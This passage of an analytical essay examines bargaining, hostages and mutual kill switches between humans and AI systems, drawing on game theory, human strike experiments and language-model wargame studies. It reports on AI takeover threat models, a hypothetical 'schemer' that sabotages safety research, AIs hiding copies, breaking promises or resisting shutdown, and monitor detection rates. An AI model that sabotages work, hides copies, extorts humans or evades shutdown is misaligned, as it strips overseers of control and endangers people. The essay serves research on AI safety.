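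Needing little helps humans more when they also have a kill switch. If the AI is fully independent, an acceptable deal exists only when *c* is greater than the share humans need. If they need 10%, the switch has to threaten more than 10% of what the AI could produce. If they need only 1%, a switch with a 2% chance of disabling the AI would be enough, although humans would still have to bargain well enough to get the 1%. The outcome then depends on whether the share humans need falls faster than their chance of doing serious damage as AI improves.

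Mohseni also reports Barnett's 2024 argument that an AI which no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them. Salib and Goldstein's prime-number AI might force people to repair its servers, but it would gain nothing by enslaving them if robots did the work better. If it could get everything it wanted without taking anything humans had, it could ignore them, and they would be as well off as before.

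Mohseni agrees that humans would lose nothing in that case. But humans could lose a great deal without any attack if the AI wanted the same things they did. An AI that could outbid people for land and electricity might leave them unable to afford either. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half once tractors and other machines had replaced them, without any attack by the machines. Barnett's argument is therefore strongest for an AI that has limited goals or can expand somewhere humans don't need, and it offers little reassurance if the AI's goals are insatiable.

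Even an AI with limited goals may resist being corrected. If humans value the power to correct it as well as their material comfort, losing that power makes them worse off even if the AI keeps them comfortable. Mohseni finds that some care for humans is then necessary however capable the AI is, and that the amount rises with the chance that humans will use their power. Suppose control accounts for 30% of what humans value and the AI is fully achieving its goal. If there is a 20% chance that humans will correct it, its level of care, α, has to be at least 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4. If the chance is 60%, α has to be at least 0.67.

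Others trust institutions to protect humans. If AI remains a tool, the people who control it become the stronger side, and their concern for everyone else takes the place of α. If AI systems have their own goals, the law might still protect humans, as it now protects people too old or ill to defend their property. Mohseni replies that somebody has to enforce the law. Once humans have lost their leverage, the enforcer would have to be either another AI, which would need to care about humans, or a restraint built into the system, which is a form of alignment. The contract and property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose face the same problem once an AI gains little from trading with humans.

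This reply may underestimate how well institutions that AI systems need for themselves would protect humans. If AI systems settled disputes with one another in the same courts humans use, an AI system that seized human property might lose the protection of those courts or the trust of its trading partners. In the model, that loss would be part of *c*, and it could be large enough to protect people who needed only 1% of the resources, even if no human could reach a switch. But AI systems could agree to protect one another's property but not that of humans, and they would have less reason to refuse such an agreement as trade with humans became less important to them.

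## Can promises or hostages be made to hold?

A growing AI may promise humans a generous share of the future and later have no reason to keep the promise. Humans have the same problem when they promise not to delete a system they may later stop needing. One old remedy is a hostage, which is something valuable that a side hands over and will lose if it breaks its word. Rulers once gave up their own children as hostages, and a tenant's deposit works the same way.

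In 1960, Schelling gave the extreme example of a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and wants to free his prisoner, but fears the prisoner will go to the police. Both would be better off if the prisoner could make a believable promise to keep quiet. Schelling suggested the prisoner could confess to a crime of his own, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, who could then expose him if he talked.

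*Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) turns this idea into a simple game. An employer can train an employee, who may then leave for a better job. Suppose, to add some numbers, that the employee gets 1 without training, 3 if he is trained and stays, and 5 if he is trained and leaves. The employer expects him to leave, so she doesn't train him. But if he first pledges something worth more than 2 to him, which he would lose by leaving, he will stay and she can safely train him. He makes the pledge willingly because he ends up with 3 instead of 1. Buying a house near the job can have the same effect without a contract.

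A pledge can also make peace possible in the small model, whose numbers are again only illustrations. In the earlier case where *s* was 0.9 for humans and 0.5 for the AI, humans gained 8 points by striking a peaceful AI, so both sides attacked and humans got only 54. Suppose humans pledge *K* points that they lose if they strike. Peace becomes an equilibrium once *K* is at least 8, and in it humans get 100 and lose none of the pledged points. The peace is still fragile if the pledge is small, because humans will hold off only if they think the chance of an AI attack is below (*K* − 8)/46. That is about 4% for a pledge of 10 points and 50% for a pledge of 31.

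A side that strikes must also lose its pledge even if the strike succeeds. Suppose the AI held the humans' pledge and they could recover it by disabling the AI. They would lose it only when their strike failed, which happens 10% of the time, so they would have to pledge 80 points instead of 8. With a kill switch, the pledge therefore needs a custodian that neither side can easily disable.

### What makes a hostage safe to give

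A good hostage is worth a lot to the giver and little to the holder. If humans pledged something worth 30 points to them and 25 to the AI, the AI could gain 25 points by inventing a violation and keeping the hostage. Raub notes that hostages the holder values have an advantage, since they compensate the victim of a broken promise. This advantage is small when the promise is not to destroy the other side, because the victim would not survive to use the compensation.

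The giver also needs protection from losing the hostage without cause. In Raub's example, the employee might fall ill and have to stop working. The larger the pledge, the more such an accident harms the giver, which is one reason real pledges are usually limited.

Finally, the giver has to believe that the holder would carry out the penalty. After a betrayal, the holder might prefer to sell the hostage back, and a giver who expects this has less to fear from breaking its word. The threat is more convincing if a custodian with fixed instructions holds the hostage, because the victim could change its mind.

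Some pledges can also serve as weapons. In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson distinguished commitments, which both sides make to protect a relationship, from threats, which one side makes to gain an advantage. Both typically involve specialised investments that are hard to reverse. Access to a city's water controls could be either, depending on how the holder chooses to use it.

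### Should humans give an AI power to harm them?

The argument for giving an AI such power is that if humans can delete it at no loss to themselves, it has little reason to believe their promise not to. If it could make them regret deleting it, it would have more reason to believe them and less reason to hide copies of itself or attack first.

Medieval rulers seem to have made a similar choice. Notes at adambrown.info summarise a study by Greif, Milgrom and Weingast of merchant guilds, which could organise boycotts of rulers who cheated foreign traders. The study's model predicts that rulers would encourage the guilds, because traders would then believe the rulers' promises of protection. Trade grew after guilds formed, which fits this explanation better than the view that guilds were simply cartels. But guilds that survived after states could protect merchants themselves often turned to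 securing privileges for their members.

The rulers gave merchants the power to stop trading, and the merchants could later resume. Handing over a weapon that could kill people or destroy a power grid is much more dangerous. In the small model, a weapon that was hard to destroy might lower the human *s* from 0.9 to 0.8 and make peace possible. But if it also raised the AI's *s* from 0.5 to 0.9, the AI would expect 108 from a strike, and peace would fail because of the AI instead.

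The AI could also use the weapon for extortion because, as in Mohseni's model, humans accept worse terms when a breakdown would hurt them more. A criminal group or hostile government might also steal the means of using it, and humans would then have exposed themselves to someone who had no part in the agreement.

Mistakes would also be far more serious if humans staked everything rather than a limited pledge. As with automatic retaliation, a 1% yearly chance of losing everything by accident would lower the value of peace by 1 point, while the same chance of wrongly losing a 31-point pledge would lower it by only 0.31. The argument about trust shows that humans may need something to lose, but not that it has to be their lives.

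### Money, chips and saved copies

Humans could pledge several less dangerous things instead.

| Pledge | What humans lose by breaking their word | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Money held in trust | The money | It may matter little in a much richer economy |
| Computer chips in a custodian's hands | Computing power | Humans may be able to take them back |
| Copies of a model's weights in a custodian's hands | Nothing, but they can no longer delete the AI for good | Thieves could run the copies |

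*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines money and chips as collateral for promises between states. They point out that a state could keep its promise until the custodian returned its money and then attack. Chips avoid this problem because the custodian can keep them indefinitely while their owner uses them remotely. An attacker might try to seize the chips, but if the custodian could destroy them at the first sign of trouble, the attacker would have to strike two targets at once.

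Saved weights limit the harm from a broken promise instead of punishing it. If an outside custodian holds a copy of an AI's weights, deleting the AI is closer to pausing it. The AI then has less to fear from humans but, like an AI that doesn't mind being switched off, it also has less to lose by attacking them. The custodian could solve this by refusing to preserve any system that had attacked, which would make the copy a hostage for the AI's good behaviour as well as a safeguard. Even so, an AI that wants to run may place little value on a guarantee that it will be stored.

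### Offers to early AI systems

Other proposals involve paying AI systems for their help. *Making deals with early schemers*, a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, proposes such deals with systems that secretly pursue their own goals but are too weak to take control. It describes a hypothetical system called CoCo-Q that sabotages safety research when it can get away with it but never attempts a takeover because it would probably fail. Its more capable successor does take over, partly because nobody discovered in time that CoCo-Q was misaligned.

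Under the proposed deal, CoCo-Q would reveal its misalignment, stop its sabotage and report the security flaws it had found. In return, its developer would give money to a foundation whose trustees had to promote the system's interests legally and safely. Most of the money would stay invested until society was stable and better tools could establish whether the AI had kept its word. The trustees would enforce the developer's side, and lawyers would make the trustees' duties as legally binding as possible. The AI could judge the offer partly by whether its training data mentioned the foundation and whether developers had kept earlier promises.

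*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (2025) describes a second scheme, which came from a discussion between the law professor Gabriel Weil and Cleo Nardo. The AI promises to be safe and useful for a fixed period. Since it cannot sign a contract under current law, the developer signs separate contracts with several people whom the AI trusts. Each publicly recommends that the AI do the work. If the AI keeps its promise and plans to spend its reward acceptably, the developer must pay these people, and they can sue the developer if it refuses. Each also promises to spend the money as the AI wishes, but no court would enforce that promise.

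The AI therefore needs to trust a few people, and to trust courts to protect those people's contracts, but it doesn't need to trust the developer or rely on courts to recognise the rights that Salib and Goldstein would give it. Nardo suggests choosing people in several countries, and wrote in a later comment that most of the scheme's credibility would come from how reliable those people are. One commenter proposed putting the money in escrow so that nobody would be tempted to keep it. Another warned that an AI takeover could happen before any court had settled a dispute.

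How much humans would have to offer an AI in a deal depends on what it could get without one. Suppose an AI values every additional share of the future equally, gets everything if it takes over and nothing if it fails, and thinks it has a 50% chance of receiving what it was promised.

| Chance that a takeover would succeed | Smallest share of the future the AI would accept |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
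| 10% | 20% |
| 50% | All of it |

This is why Redwood Research concentrates on early systems, which it defines as having no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control. Humans could benefit from a deal with one of these systems even if they gave up a lot in return. If its help raised their chance of keeping control from 60% to 70%, they could give it a tenth of what they kept and still expect to keep 63% on average.

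Stronger systems might accept a deal if their goals were easy to satisfy. An AI that cared only about its own comfort, for example, or about some limited project, might want no more than a thousandth of the future's resources. It would accept that thousandth even if a takeover had a 49% chance of success. But humans would have to know that its goals were limited, and any AI would have a reason to exaggerate how much it wanted.

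Stephen Fowler, a commenter on Nardo's post, objects to the whole approach because he fears that it would give AI systems new ways to blackmail and manipulate people, and that individual researchers would negotiate on their own. Paying whichever systems argue best for payment could reward the most manipulative ones. Nardo agrees that AI systems should not control large resources until the world is much safer. This delay would limit the danger but make the AI wait longer for its reward.

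### How could an AI tell that an offer was real?

The main obstacle is that humans control much of what an AI system observes. They can write its instructions, erase its memory and show it forged emails or contracts. They can run thousands of copies in slightly different situations and keep whichever answer they like. Researchers already test AI systems in invented situations, so a system that receives an offer has good reason to suspect that the offer is a test.

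Suppose that nine out of ten such offers are tests and humans honour all the real ones. The AI then has a 10% chance of receiving what it was offered, and even a system with a 1% chance of taking over will demand 10% of the future instead of 2%. Humans could offer more, but an extravagant offer looks even more like a test.

The AI also takes a risk by negotiating at all. If it admits to being misaligned, its developer learns something valuable, while the AI may not even remember the conversation. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* proposes three remedies:

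- **No deception about deals.** Developers would stop using fake offers in experiments and forbid their employees to lie in real negotiations. They could still invent other situations, including fake opportunities to seize power.
- **An honesty string.** Developers would choose a particular sequence of text and always tell the truth when it appeared. They would filter it out of messages from ordinary users, so that nobody else could use it to make lies believable.
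- **Compensation.** If an AI helped humans at its own expense, they would later pay it enough that it did not regret helping, up to the value of the benefit they received. Developers would save its weights so that they could work out what it was owed and pay it.

In all three, the developer makes the promise and largely has to enforce it on itself. Public commitments would make cheating more embarrassing. They would also produce years of online discussion, which future systems would see in their training data and might recognise as too varied to be fake. Digital signatures would help less than they seem to, because a language model would probably need outside software to check them, and the developer could tamper with that software.

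A developer could not keep a system's complete trust while remaining free to test it with any lie. The post suggests choosing one or the other for each model, and warning the models that will face fake offers. It also cites an experiment in which Anthropic offered its model Claude a deal to reveal any disagreement with its training, and kept its main commitments. The precedent is imperfect because part of the setting was fictional.

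Giving the AI more contact with the outside world would make fraud harder. Nardo notes that faking a video call with a well-known person is harder than faking an email. But an AI that can freely explore the internet to check its contract can also use that freedom to escape or find accomplices. So the more tightly humans control an AI, the less reason it may have to believe them.

### Would a superintelligence keep an old promise?

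Humans might not be able to trust an AI even if it trusted them. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers a young AI that humans could still shut down. The AI offers them a large part of the universe's resources if they let it grow into a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would break this promise for two reasons.

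First, an AI would probably not value promises for their own sake. People sometimes keep their word even when nobody could punish them for breaking it. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to evolution, since a general dislike of cheating was easier to evolve than the ability to calculate when a reputation mattered. Training would shape an AI differently, so it might calculate the value of its reputation without acquiring anything like honour. Even people often break promises to those much weaker than themselves, as European settlers did when they broke treaties with Native American peoples who could no longer resist them.

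The AI would also have no practical reason to keep its promise, because humans could no longer punish it. A binding commitment would help only if humans could recognise one. Suppose a rival developer is two months away from building an AI that would destroy both humanity and the young AI. Humans and the young AI both badly want a deal, but humans still cannot tell a sincere promise from a false or mistaken one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to someone deciding whether to buy a used car for $8,000 that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The purchase makes sense only if the car has at least an 80% chance of working, and needing a car badly does not make this one more likely to work.

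The young AI may not know what it will want later, either. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four.

Their argument is strong against deals in which humans give up control first and the AI does its part afterwards. It applies less to Redwood Research's proposal, in which the AI works first and humans pay it later, while humans are still in control. Humans can check some of that work immediately. If CoCo-Q reports a security flaw, for instance, engineers can confirm that the flaw exists whatever CoCo-Q's motives are.

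Yudkowsky and Soares themselves accept that weaker AI systems may keep deals, especially if training has made them act like honourable people. Redwood Research adds that a system waiting for its payment has a stake in humans staying in control. This incentive works only if the payment is worth more to the AI than its other opportunities, so it becomes less reliable as the AI's chance of taking over grows. Deals with weak systems don't bind stronger ones, though they may help humans prepare for them.

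### Programs that can read each other

Two computer programs may be able to cooperate without hostages or reputations. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a game in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing a move. The programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where peace is worth 3 each and mutual attack 1 each, both players could submit a program that keeps the peace if the other program is identical to it and attacks otherwise. Each then gets 3. A player who submitted anything else would be attacked and get at most 1. Peace is therefore an equilibrium even if they play only once, because changing the program immediately changes what the other side does.

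A single extra space in one program's code would make these programs attack each other. In 2014, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, described a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages.

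Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although this seems circular because each needs a proof about the other first. The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. It says that if a logical system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can also prove the statement. Here the statement is that both FairBots cooperate. If it were provable, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make it true. By Löb's theorem, the proof therefore exists, and both programs find it.

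Humans cannot easily join such an arrangement, because nobody can read a person's decisions from their brain, and people can change their minds after promising something. Developers can read every number in a neural network, but they cannot generally work out from them what it will do in a new situation. An AI could offer tools for interpreting its own mind, but humans would have to trust the tools and also predict how the AI would decide after it had become much more capable. A proof about the program they were shown would not cover a hidden copy with different weights.

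Part of the idea could still work with simple machines. The two sides might agree on a short program that released money or unlocked a data centre under conditions they could both read. They would need to understand only the program, not each other's minds. But if the program released money after "good behaviour", somebody or something would still have to decide what counted as that, and the AI would have to check that the program it had read was the one running.

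### How states try to show restraint

States have long faced the problem of reassuring others while growing stronger. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them as independent countries. If it failed, a rival might start a preventive war.

Their model shows that spending money to prove good intentions may not work. Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 100, and a later chance to dominate its rival would be worth 50 to an aggressive government but nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would pay up to 100 to avoid the war, while the aggressive one would pay up to 150, because it would also gain the chance to dominate. An aggressive government would therefore be willing to match any payment a restrained one would make. In the earlier example, a gesture could identify the peaceful side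 because an aggressor could still expect to do fairly well in a fight.

A penalty that applies only if the government breaks its promise is more useful. A restrained government would never incur it, and a penalty of 60 would deter an aggressive government that could gain 50 from domination. But if AI raised that gain to 500, the same penalty would be too small. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which a restrained government may later become aggressive or lose power to one that is.

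The most ambitious solution is to give up the ability to attack. The United States could build AI systems that refused to help with an attack, but it would have to show that it had no secret systems and that its systems would not help build successors without the same limits. It could also build weapons that fired only in response to an attack. Reliably determining who had attacked first would be hard, so a simpler limit, such as a lock that disabled the weapon inside certain borders, might be easier to verify.

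Patell and Guest also consider a kill switch that a state would install against itself, which would automatically cut power to its most important military data centres if that state struck first. Unlike automatic retaliation, this would not require the victim to keep any weapons. However, a rival could try to trigger the device by faking evidence of an attack. Locking the data centres temporarily would do less damage after a false alarm than destroying them, but would also be a weaker deterrent. Patell and Guest accept that governments are very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

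Weaker measures may be enough when a rival is uncertain. Suppose the rival would lose 100 in a preventive war and 1,000 if the United States dominated it, so it prefers war if it thinks the chance of domination is above 10%. It sees a 50% chance that AI could make domination possible, a 50% chance that the United States would then get there first, and a 50% chance that the United States would use its advantage. Multiplying these gives a 12.5% chance of domination, so the rival attacks. If public commitments and stronger oversight by Congress lowered the last figure to 30%, the total would fall to 7.5%, and the rival would wait.

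An AI system that was unsure whether humans would delete it could respond to partial reassurance in the same way. Humans might keep the power to pause it at once but require a waiting period and the approval of several independent custodians before deleting it permanently. This would be easier to arrange than most of the measures for states, because humans would give up very little. But an AI system may have to rely on evidence that humans choose to show it, and on human custodians who would side with other humans in a crisis. A rival state can use its own satellites and spies to check what it is told, and it can ask other countries to act as custodians.

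## What do experiments and recent events show?

Humans and powerful AI systems have never held kill switches over each other, so nobody can test the theory directly. But researchers can give two people the power to wipe out each other's earnings, or ask language models what they would do in a similar position. The events of 2026 also give some idea of how well humans can switch AI systems off and how much harm those systems could do to humans.

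### Striking out of fear

*Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) studied whether people attack somebody simply because that person could attack them. Two players sit at separate computers with 1,500 yen each. Either can pay 100 yen to press a button that takes 1,000 yen from the other player and disables that player's button. If neither presses before the time runs out, both keep all their money.

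Nobody can earn anything by pressing the button, so a player who presses it must either want to hurt the other or fear that the other will press first. In *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017) separated these motives by giving some pairs only one button. Almost half of the players pressed when both had a button, but only 1 of 26 did when the other player had none, so most of the presses came from fear.

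The fear was also reasonable, given how other people played. If both players are equally fast, a player who presses earns 1,400 yen when the other waits and 950 on average when the other also presses. A player who waits earns 1,500 yen when the other also waits and 500 when the other presses. A player who cares only about money should therefore press if the chance that the other will press is above about 18%. If half of all players press, those who press can expect 1,175 yen and those who wait only 1,000. Players who press out of fear give others more reason to fear an attack, as in Schelling's account of surprise attack.

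In the small model, these payoffs correspond to *v* = 100, *w* = 90 and *s* = 1, if we count the victim's 500 yen as 0. Peace is an equilibrium because it is worth more than even a strike that is certain to succeed. But if half of all players press, about three in four pairs end in a strike.

Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, repeated the game with 399 students, some of whom played in groups. The 2017 experiment had 176 students. The table gives the payoffs in yen and the results for games between two individuals. The thresholds are calculated the same way as the 18% above.

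| Experiment | Both wait | A player strikes first | The other strikes first | Waiting is best while the chance of attack is below | Players who struck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1,500 | 1,400 | 500 | 18% | Almost half |
| 2016 | 500 | 400 | 100 | 40% | About 40% |
| 2017 | 1,000 | 900 | 500 | 33% | 19% |

The evidence that fear makes some people strike is much stronger than the evidence on how many will. People struck about twice as often in 2016 as in 2017, although the thresholds were close, so the thresholds alone don't explain their choices. They may have paid more attention to how much they could lose, which was 80% of their money in 2016 and 50% in 2017. But the experiments differed in other ways too, and even the original payoffs produced a strike rate of only about 30% when the experimenters first sorted players into groups.

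Being in different groups did not by itself make people more likely to strike. In the 2017 experiment, Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi sorted people by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, then paired each with a member of the same group or the other one. The strike rate was 19.3% in both cases. This is mildly encouraging, but people with different tastes in paintings differ far less than a person and an AI system do, and the two groups had no history of conflict. Men struck more often than women, at 30% against 5%.

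In the original game, almost all the players who struck did so within the first second. They must have decided before the clock started, so any reassurance would have had to come before then.

In the 2016 experiment by Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, groups of three facing one person struck about twice as often as players in any other arrangement. The researchers had expected people to fear a group of three more than one person, and so to strike groups more often. One possible reason for the result is that a group had 1,200 yen to lose and a single player only 400. Another is that the groups expected a lone opponent to strike out of fear. If so, they were mistaken, because people facing a group did not strike significantly more often than people facing one opponent. A government that assumed a cornered AI system was about to attack could make the same mistake.

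Fear does not always lead to a strike. In a first experiment with groups in *Preemptive Strikes or not* (Song, 2023), people facing a possible threat felt intense fear and hope but were no more likely to strike.

### Rockets, secrecy and trade

The pre-emptive strike game lasts less than a minute, but in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014), two people earned money over many rounds, and either could "deactivate" the other in any round. The victim lost everything earned so far, earned much less afterwards and could never hit back. Abbink and de Haan compared four versions of the game to separate spite, fear of spite and trust. They found that players showed no pure spite but strongly feared it, and that mutual trust could make them much less hostile.

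Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) report in *Arms Races and Conflict* that up to 80% of players in that game struck out of fear. Playing many rounds did not prevent this, because a victim could not punish the attacker in the next round.

Abbink, Dong and Huang then added weapons, in an experiment with 228 students in Australia. In each of 12 rounds, a player earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 from a lottery and could buy one "rocket" for AU$1. A strike cost AU$1.50. A player with more rockets than the other could strike safely, while a player with fewer would only disable themselves. If both had the same number, a strike disabled both. Anyone disabled lost all their earlier lottery winnings and 90% of later ones. The experimenters ran four versions:

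| Version | Pairs in which somebody struck |
|---|---|
| Players see each other's rockets | 13 of 29 (45%) |
| Players cannot see each other's rockets | 3 of 29 (10%) |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead, and the two can trade | 7 of 26 (27%) |

When players could see that they had equal numbers, retaliation was certain and nobody struck, as Wohlstetter and Schelling would have expected. But in 17 of the 29 pairs one player got ahead at some point, and 13 of those 17 ended in a strike, usually as soon as the gap appeared.

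Players struck less often when they could not see each other's rockets. In 16 of the pairs with hidden rockets, one player was ahead without knowing it, and none of those players struck. One of the three strikes that did happen was a player's mistake in the first round. These results favour keeping the size of a retaliatory force secret, but only when the other side knows that a force may exist. Every player knew that the opponent could be buying rockets, whereas humans may have no idea that an AI system has hidden copies. Players spent about as much on rockets in both versions.

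A small advantage was more dangerous than a large one. Of the 21 strikes in the version with a head start, 15 came when the players were half a rocket apart. Seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets. A player could buy only one rocket per round, so a leader that far ahead could not fall behind in the next round and had time to see a threat coming. This fits Chassang and Padro i Miquel's result that peace can survive between very unequal sides.

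Trade reduced strikes even though one player was always ahead. In each round, the two players could divide AU$7 if they agreed on a split. They nearly always chose equal shares of AU$3.50, which was more than the best lottery prize. A strike ended the trading, and the share of pairs in which somebody struck fell from 70% without trade to 27% with it. This is more direct evidence for Salib and Goldstein's proposal than the studies of voters and trading cities, because the experiment measured strikes. However, attackers in this game could not seize any of the gains from trade, the condition under which trade worked best in the small model.

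Arming for defense could easily look like aggression to others. Of the players who bought rockets in the two versions with an equal start, 82% later said they wanted insurance or security, and fewer than 5% said they wanted to disable the other player.

### Striking before the balance shifts

In all these games the attacker lost money by striking, so they test fear much better than greed. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, tested a game in which a strike could be profitable. It resembles the earlier two-year example of shifting power. There are two stages, each with a pot of 1, and the rising player makes the offers. Only the declining player can start a war, which removes any fear of a surprise attack.

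The winner of a war takes both pots, and fighting costs each player *C*. If the declining player has a chance *P* of winning in the first stage, war is worth 2*P* − *C* to that player. The rising player can credibly offer no more than the whole first pot, which is worth 1, so the theory predicts war whenever 2*P* − *C* is above 1. With *P* = 0.8 and *C* = 0.4, for example, war is worth 1.2 and no credible offer can prevent it. If *C* rises to 0.7, war is worth 0.9 and a generous first offer can prevent it.

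As predicted, people fought less often when the shift in power was smaller and when the rising player could make a binding promise, but the differences were much smaller than the theory implies. They also fought less when they could send each other messages beforehand or played repeatedly with the same partner. When fighting was very expensive, wars almost disappeared as long as the rising player's first offer was large enough. Abbink and colleagues report that a 2011 experiment by Tingley found more preventive wars when players gave more weight to the future. Patience had the same effect in the model of a permanent victory.

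The experiments suggest that the theory is incomplete, because people often struck when peace paid them best, and some kept the peace when the theory predicted they would fight. The stakes were small, though. Players in the rocket experiment took home about AU$31.50 on average, and nobody lost more than part of the day's earnings. Nearly all the players in these games were students, and none were AI systems.

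### How language models choose

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 scenarios based on a public list of AI risks. GPT-5.1, one of the models tested, wrote the scenarios, each with the payoffs of one of six standard games. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must choose between accepting limits on autonomous weapons and speeding up their development, without knowing what a rival state will do. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up.

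In the main test, each model played against itself. Cobben and colleagues counted how often it made the choice that was best for the two sides together:

| Game | Scenarios | Best choice for both sides together |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% |
| Assurance game | 317 | 57% |
| Coordination (both must choose the same option) | 180 | 80% |
| Battle of the sexes (the same, but each prefers a different option) | 141 | 47% |
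| No conflict | 28 | 100% |

The overall rate was 61%. Models were more careful in chicken, where mutual attack is the worst result for both, than in the prisoner's dilemma. This is some support for the idea that the prospect of mutual ruin restrains them, at least on paper. But the averages hide enormous differences:

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% |
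| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |

Cooperation should be easier in the assurance game, where it is an equilibrium, and Gemini 3 Flash fits this pattern well. GPT-5.2, however, cooperated more often when cooperating was against its interest than in the assurance game, where trust alone would have been enough. The payoffs can't explain this. One possible explanation is that the safe but less valuable option in the assurance scenarios sounds like the responsible choice in a story about a serious risk.

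The wording strongly affected the models' choices. When Cobben and colleagues added the payoffs to the story as numbers, the share of choices that were best for both sides fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. When they removed the story and left only the numbers, the models defected in about 91% of the prisoner's dilemmas, compared with roughly half when they read the story. A model's behavior in a test with bare payoffs may therefore be a poor guide to its behavior in a realistic setting, and vice versa.

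Cobben and colleagues also tested changes to the rules. A trusted mediator who privately recommended a choice to each side raised the rate of jointly best choices by 31 points, while binding contracts raised it by only 3. In chicken, models often drove straight on after reading that the other side would swerve, and mutual crashes rose from 6% of cases to 38% with contracts and 26% with messages. Reassurance is useful in an assurance game, but in chicken a side that offers it shows the other that it can safely attack.

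### Language models with nuclear weapons

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied longer conflicts. Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each also announced what it intended to do, and the announcement did not have to be true. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew it was an accident.

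Several results count against deterrence. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance, and conflicts sped up when both sides' threats were highly credible. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. No model gave way or withdrew, even under severe pressure. At most, they reduced the level of violence.

Deadlines changed how the models played. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a time limit and 75% of those with one. Payne describes it as apparently passive in the open-ended games but willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat by a deadline. This behaviour resembles the problem of the known last round. Claude Sonnet 4 won every open-ended game but only a third of those with a deadline.

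But the game may have encouraged some of this aggression. Every match had a winner. If neither side had won outright by the end, the win went to the side with the higher status. Two AI models therefore could not both succeed by keeping the peace, whereas two sides in the small model can.

Payne also mentions a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, who compared language models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

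### Why written scenarios are weak evidence

A language model that loses a fictional war isn't deleted, and its next conversation starts as if the war had never happened. These tests therefore lack the threat of being disabled, which a mutual kill switch depends on entirely, and they offer no real gain from victory. The students at least lost a little money when they misjudged each other.

The models were also playing roles. A model playing a defence minister may write what it expects a defence minister to do, based on the books and articles it learned from. Such tests are worth running because they show something about how the model might advise a real minister, but they show much less about what it would do to protect itself or its own goals, if it has any.

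Some models might also behave well because they suspect a test. Cobben and colleagues looked for such suspicion in the written reasoning of ten models and found signs of it in only 0.34% of the samples. That is somewhat reassuring, but the check could detect only suspicions that a model wrote down. In other experiments, some AI systems have interfered with attempts to shut them down, although it's still unclear how far this reflects a wish to keep running.

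The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since released much stronger ones. Cobben and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and how often it made the jointly best choice, so it is hard to predict how newer models would score.

### What humans can switch off

Evidence about real kill switches comes from AI companies, which stopped some of their own systems in 2026. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that no single button can turn off AI. A company can shut down individual servers, but a powerful system runs on many computers. Researchers don't yet know whether humans could stop a system designed to evade them.

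Companies are therefore building several partial switches. One from MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, can stop a single request, one AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) or a customer's whole account. It also blocks the passwords and other credentials that an agent needs. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced chips should work only with a valid licence. Such a switch could stop a system wherever it was running, but only if every country with these chips took part and nobody found a way round the lock.

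A kill switch is of little use unless somebody knows when to press it. At OpenAI, an AI monitor reads what agents write as they reason and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI wants to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems, which would be faster but would remove the person who might recognise a mistake.

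Axios reports a test of monitoring at Anthropic that shows how often an AI system might still escape detection. The monitor faced each of 40 simulated attacks ten times. It never caught 20 of them and caught only 8 every time, so in a single run it must have caught between about 23% and 47% of the attacks on average. In the earlier illustration of small violations, the threat of a one-round pause was sufficient if the chance of detection was above about 6%, while a 10% cut in income required 56%. At the detection rates in this test, the pause would therefore be a sufficient threat, but the cut in income would not.

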